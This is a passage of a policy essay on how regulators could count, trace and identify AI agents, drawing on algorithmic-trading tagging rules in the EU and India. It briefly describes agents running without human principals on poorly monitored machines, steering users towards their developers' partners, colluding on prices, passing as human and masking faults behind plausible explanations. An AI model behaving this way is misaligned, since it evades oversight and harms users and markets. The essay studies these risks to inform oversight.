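Labor statisticians want to know how much human work agents do, and in which occupations. Suppose a human claims handler would need two hours for each of the insurer's 3,000 daily claims. The agents then do 6,000 hours of human work a day, as much as 750 people working eight hours each. The insurer has an average of 208 agents running and starts 15,000 a day, and neither count is close to 750.

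Even the figure of 750 could differ from the number of jobs lost, because some of those handlers might move to harder cases, and cheaper processing might lead the insurer to sell more policies. To estimate the effect on employment, statisticians would have to compare similar firms or occupations that use agents to different degrees.

The available data on occupations also disagree. Office and administrative work accounted for 15% of use on Anthropic's API in November 2025, but only about 1% of the tool downloads in *How are AI agents used?*. A statistics office that relied on the downloads would probably miss most of the effect on clerks. It would do better to survey workers about which tasks they now give to agents and how long those tasks used to take.

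A consistent error does little harm when regulators are following trends. If a survey always misses a fifth of agent work, it will still give the right growth rate. But the questions have to stay the same, and the US Census Bureau changed the questions in its survey in 2025.

### Quantities and precision by task

The error limits in this table are rough judgements based on the examples above.

| Task | Quantity needed | Tolerable error | Best available source |
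|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate an incident rate | Runs of the same kind, and the share of incidents reported | 20% to 30%, with about 50 reports | The companies that report the incidents |
| Judge an agent with no known failures | Independent runs, and the share of failures that someone would notice | About 20% | Test records and deployers' logs |
| Detect bias across companies | Decisions, by group of applicants | About 10%, if equal for every group | Employers' and vendors' records |
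| Limit shared failures | Share of agents on each model, and how often models fail together | About 5 percentage points for shares | Model companies' usage by sector, and joint tests |
| Prevent agent bank runs | Money that agents can withdraw at once | Less than the bank's margin of spare cash | Banks' account records |
| Apply a size threshold | Each company's users or revenue | Large far from the threshold, very small near it | Audited company figures |
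| Plan for an outage | Peak load on each provider, and spare capacity | About 20% for backups | Model and cloud companies' logs |
| Plan for rare disasters | Largest plausible loss | A factor of three | Scenarios from insurers and central banks |
| Staff a regulator | Cases expected, and hours per case | About 25% | Last year's caseload |
| Track effects on jobs | Hours of human work that agents do, by occupation | One or two percentage points for yearly changes | Repeated surveys of workers and firms |

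## Oversight tasks that depend on knowing who is responsible

If an agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, the customer, the bank and the police need to find out whose agent it was and get that person or company to act. How many agents the country has makes no difference to them. Much of a regulator's daily work is like this, and it depends on being able to trace each consequential action to someone responsible for it.

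METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in in detail because it knew whose agents were involved. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that future attacks could be harder to attribute, for example if whoever deploys the agents hides their involvement.

### What each task requires

Suppose the insurer's motor-claims agent starts paying invoices from a garage that doesn't exist.

Investigators first have to trace the bank's record of a payment to the insurer, which is what an agent identifier is for. They then need the agent's activity log, which shows the instructions it received, the documents it read, the tools it called and the work its sub-agents did. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to be kept long after the agent is gone, because some harm appears only later. If the insurer deleted the log after 72 hours, it would be gone by the time its accountants found the false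 invoices at the end of the month. Investigators may also have to combine several agents' logs if one agent took over another's task and notes. The company that runs the invoice system should keep its own log too, since the insurer might be tempted to alter its copy.

Liability depends on what people authorised as well as what happened. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platforms the agent may use, whether it must ask before spending, and whether it may delegate work to other agents. If the agent cheats its customers, a court would want a dated record of its permissions, every later change, and who approved each one. In the insurer's case, if an employee had raised the agent's payment limit from $2,000 to $20,000 the week before,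 the record of that change could matter more than thousands of pages of the agent's reasoning.

An identifier doesn't settle who should pay, since the insurer, the software vendor and the model company might all be partly at fault. Hadfield and colleagues propose an "agent bill of materials" that lists the models and provider behind an agent, which would at least show which companies to question.

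Stopping the agent requires a contact who can switch it off at any hour. American police often had to wait up to 48 hours for a drone owner's name. During a 48-hour delay, the insurer's agents would process another 6,000 claims. The contact also needs a list of the sub-agents, because stopping the lead agent may leave them running. In 2024 Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

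Switching everything off can also do harm if other work depends on the agent. The contact should therefore be able to suspend payments and leave the rest running. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing suspicious activity until the deployer confirms that the user approves, much as banks suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. If the cause is a faulty update, the regulator needs to know that the insurer has found every affected agent, which requires a complete count only of that company's agents with that fault.

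To compensate victims, somebody has to know who they are. Suppose the faulty update also underpaid 500 policyholders by $200 each. If the log records which version handled each claim, the insurer can find all 500, including those who never noticed, and pay the $100,000 it owes them. Otherwise it will probably pay only those who complain. There also has to be enough money to pay victims, so a record of the deployer's insurance may be as useful to them as the deployer's name.

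### How financial markets identify algorithms

Stock markets have had to trace the actions of fast, numerous programs for years. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that EU law treats trading as algorithmic if a computer decides any aspect of an order beyond where to send it or how to process the completed trade. A ten-line program and a language model can both meet this definition, so supervisors don't have to decide which programs are intelligent.

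MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. Its Article 48 requires exchanges to be able to identify which orders came from algorithms, which algorithm created each order, and who initiated the order. Trading firms provide this information by flagging their orders. A related regulation, 2017/589, requires each firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for every order, and to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

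Suppose a program floods an exchange with orders for a bank's shares and cancels them milliseconds later. The exchange searches its records, finds that one algorithm at one firm sent them all, and contacts the firm, which cancels any remaining orders. A supervisor can then ask for the records and work out whether the program was faulty or the firm was trying to mislead other traders. The exchange, the firm and the supervisor can do all this without knowing how many trading programs are running in Europe.

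According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a trading firm that uses a supplier's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for following the rules. It must also approve, record and timestamp every material change to its algorithms. CMS adds that some firms may not realise they are using algorithms, because the algorithms are embedded in outside providers' systems. Companies could easily make the same mistake with agents built into office software.

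India has extended identification to small investors' trading algorithms. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a February circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India, the country's market regulator, requires brokers to get the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer. Every order from an algorithm must also carry an identifier that the exchange provides. If the algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can use a "kill switch" to stop orders with that identifier while other trading continues.

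The companies that supply the algorithms must join an exchange's approved list, though SEBI doesn't regulate them. The circular makes them the broker's agents in the legal sense, so the broker has to handle customers' complaints about them. Brokers also have to give each customer's connection its own key and accept the connection only from a fixed internet address (a static IP).

People who write their own programs face lighter rules and have to register a program only if it exceeds a set speed. The National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) puts the threshold at ten orders a second. Slower programs still need a standardised tag, which lets the exchange trace their orders to a broker and a customer without registering each program separately.

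The number of registered algorithms would therefore be a poor count of the programs in use. It would leave out most slow homemade programs. It could also rise when suppliers update their products, because any change to an algorithm's logic requires a new registration if its workings are hidden from users. Neither problem prevents the exchange from finding out who is responsible for an order.

### How well the tags have worked

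India's scheme was due to begin in August 2025, but after two extensions it became binding on all brokers only in April 2026. According to SEBI (2025), most brokers needed more time to change their systems. An economy-wide identification scheme for agents would involve far more companies, most with no experience of anything similar.

Some brokers may already be trying to get around the rules. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the National Stock Exchange warned brokers and algorithm suppliers against classifying ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" clients. That category is for people who write their own algorithms. They must sign a statement that they qualify, and they give up access to the exchange's complaints process for losses their algorithm's logic causes.

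A misclassified customer could therefore lose protection against mistakes in a program someone else wrote. A broker that fails to get the signed statement faces a penalty of ₹5,000 per client, up to ₹100,000, so failures beyond the first 20 clients don't increase the penalty. Even if the exchange traces every order correctly, a false classification can leave the wrong person with the loss.

NSE automatically rejects orders with certain invalid digits in their identification field, but a broker can still put a valid tag on the wrong order.

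SEBI's statistics contain a similar error. A forum post, *Number of Traders*, reproduces SEBI's finding that 13% of 9.57 million individual traders, or about 1.2 million people, used algorithms. That figure is too high because it includes people who were counted only because a broker's algorithm closed their positions near the end of the trading day. An investigator who made the same mistake would question the customer instead of the broker.

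Neither the EU nor India seems to have published figures on how often tags have led supervisors to a culprit or how much harm tags have prevented. Eight years after the EU's rules took effect, its markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued guidance on areas where national supervisors' practices had diverged, including testing and outsourced algorithms. The precedent is good evidence that companies can tag huge numbers of fast automated actions, but weak evidence that tagging makes markets safer.

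Orders are also easier to tag than most of what agents do. Every order on an exchange arrives in a standard format from a member the exchange already knows, and the exchange can refuse it. Banks have that kind of control over payments, but nobody has it over emails or website visits.

### When nobody answers for an agent

Some agents may have no known principal. Hadfield and colleagues describe AIs that might try to run themselves on poorly monitored computers, with no human behind them. In Arbel and colleagues' home-network story, the agents had owners, but nobody would admit to running the one that approved the connection.

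A regulator can still act against such an agent through the companies it depends on. A cloud company can shut down the machine and a bank can freeze the account, even if neither knows who started the agent. Hadfield and colleagues also consider limiting the kinds of transactions agents may make, but they warn that strict limits could drive agents towards cryptocurrencies, which usually have no identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. They suggest training models to refuse to use cryptocurrencies unless a human has explicitly told them to. This might work for agents on a model company's own servers, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusal out of it.

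Victims of untraceable agents might still be able to get compensation. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, using a levy on motor insurers. Model companies or insurers could pay for a similar fund for agents. To set the levy, the fund would have to estimate losses from untraceable agents, which it could do from past claims without counting the agents.

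A more serious objection is that the harm may be spread over so many actions that regulators would learn little from tracing any one of them. Chan and colleagues worry that agents could subtly favour their developers' interests. Suppose a shopping agent steers users towards its developer's partners, and users pay an average of $2 more per purchase. Over 50 million purchases, they would lose $100 million. Even if every purchase could be traced to the agent, its user and its developer, no single receipt would look suspicious.

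Agents from competing companies could also learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. An investigator could identify all the sellers and find that each had given its agent a legal instruction. Likewise, when thousands of agents fail together because they share a model, an investigator could identify every operator and find only legal instructions. To detect these harms, a regulator has to compare the behaviour of many agents.

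According to Chan and colleagues, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US market regulator, collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can combine their accounts at different brokers. Otherwise, a trader could build up a dangerously large position through ten brokers and look small at each. A regulator could similarly use agent identifiers to find out how much one deployer's agents were buying across several markets.

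Links also don't help with harm that goes unnoticed, because people look up an identifier only when they suspect something. Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will be enough when agents work at great speed and scale and people can't interpret their decisions. A regulator could review a random sample of completed tasks, including ones that drew no complaints. If one task in 1,000 has a particular fault, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. The reviewer still has to recognise the fault, which may be difficult if the agent has written a plausible explanation.

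### Privacy and power

If every agent had to identify itself everywhere, the records would cover much of its user's life. A personal assistant might book a medical test, write to a divorce lawyer and buy a train ticket in one afternoon. Chan and colleagues point out that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because much of their activity passes through a few deployers. They warn that governments or deployers could abuse this access.

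Even a register that doesn't record what agents did could reveal private information about their users. If a clinic and a lawyer each checked the identifier of the same person's assistant, the register's operator could learn that the person had dealt with both. Thieves could steal that information, and a government looking for its critics could demand it. A register that seems acceptable in a country with independent courts might be dangerous in one without them, and a country can lose such courts after building the register.

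Identification could also make large companies more powerful. If banks and websites accepted agents only from certified deployers, people would feel pressure to use those deployers, even if they kept excessive records or offered poor service. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who needs an agent that works in a language with little training data, a market the certified companies might not consider worth serving. More people would also depend on the same few companies, which would add to the risk of shared failures. Asking cloud providers to do the monitoring would raise a similar problem, since the few that dominate the market could learn a great deal about society from their customers' activity.

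The usual reply is to collect less information when less is at stake. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to the rules for people, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They would require more information about agents that open accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

Their article also describes a method that workshop participants designed in August 2026 to identify agents without naming their owners. An independent registry would check who the agent's principal was and issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In existing identity systems, "pairwise" means that each business receives a different identifier for the same person. The clinic and the lawyer could not match their records, but the registry could trace both identifiers to the principal. The registry could leave the most sensitive information with a neutral third party, which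 would release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm.

A business could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask the registry for more, such as proof that the agent is authorized to spend a large sum. This seems much better than putting the owner's name on every request, but it gives a lot of power to whoever runs the registry and whoever can order it to disclose names. Several competing registries would limit how much information each one holds, but they might also compete for owners by asking them fewer questions.

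To avoid dependence on large deployers, Chan and colleagues suggest free, open-source tools that would let people add identifiers to agents they run themselves. They cite Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. But these certificates show only that the holder controls a web address, and a fraudster can get one. Finding out who the holder is costs money and requires personal information, so a free and anonymous identifier would not give victims anyone to sue.

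Another option is to publish totals and keep individual records private. Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, with figures on misuse, cheating and other behaviour after release. Companies could add small random errors to sensitive figures. If a bank processed 10,240 agent payments to clinics and published a total that was off by about 50, the figure would still be accurate to about half a percent, but nobody could reliably tell whether it included a particular patient. Such reports would help a regulator notice harm spread over many agents, but they would not help trace a stolen payment, which requires the individual record that the random errors protect.

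### Narrower alternatives to a universal register

Most benefits of identification don't require a list of every agent. A government could register only large deployers or only agents in high-risk sectors, or it could require identifiers only for certain actions.

| Option | What a regulator would gain | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Universal register | A named owner for every agent on the list | Owners who stay off it, and a heavy cost to privacy |
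| Register of large deployers | Emergency contacts for most commercial agents | Small operators and agents on private computers |
| Register for high-risk sectors | Detailed records where mistakes do the most harm | Agents that work across several sectors |
| Identifiers for payments, contracts and critical systems | Someone who answers for each of these actions | Harm that involves none of them, and disguised agents |

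A register of large deployers would be the easiest to build. It might have only a few hundred entries, each with a contact who could stop an agent at night or find everyone affected by a faulty update. The government could leave out people who run an agent for themselves, which would remove most of the privacy problem, but the register would also miss criminals who run agents on rented servers.

Registering agents in high-risk sectors would build on the existing supervision of hospitals and banks. But one agent can do work that several regulators oversee. Chan and colleagues mention agents that provide both financial and legal services. If a general-purpose assistant helps a user choose a mortgage and then drafts the contract, the financial and legal regulators could each assume that the other was responsible, or both could require separate registration.

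Requiring identifiers for particular actions avoids that problem, because the rule would apply to any agent that tried to make a payment, sign a contract or enter a critical system. It would work whether the agent ran in a foreign data centre or on a home computer, as long as the bank or system owner checked for an identifier. It would also intrude less on privacy, because an assistant that reads 300 web pages, compares twelve hotels and books one would have to identify itself only when it booked.

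Some harm would escape, because an agent can harass someone or spread a false story without paying for anything. Agents that pass as human would escape too, as they could under the A-corp plan. Chan and colleagues suggest looking for ways people could prove they are human without revealing their identity. Such a check would be easier to justify for a large bank transfer than for reading the news.

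A government could also encourage identification without banning unidentified agents. Chan and colleagues propose that courts consider compliance when deciding the liability of people who run their own agents. They compare this to American health privacy law, under which following recognised standards can reduce an organisation's fines. This would give a careful hobbyist a reason to keep logs and use an identifier, but it would not influence someone who expected never to face a court.

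Most governments would probably do best to start with identifiers for large payments and access to critical systems, together with a short register of large deployers. If an unknown agent emptied a bank account, regulators could use the payment identifier to find its owner. If a popular agent started malfunctioning everywhere, they could use the register to find whom to call. Neither measure would necessarily have helped in the home-network story, because the agents entered a defence contractor's network with default credentials, and a network that accepts those is unlikely to check for agent identifiers.
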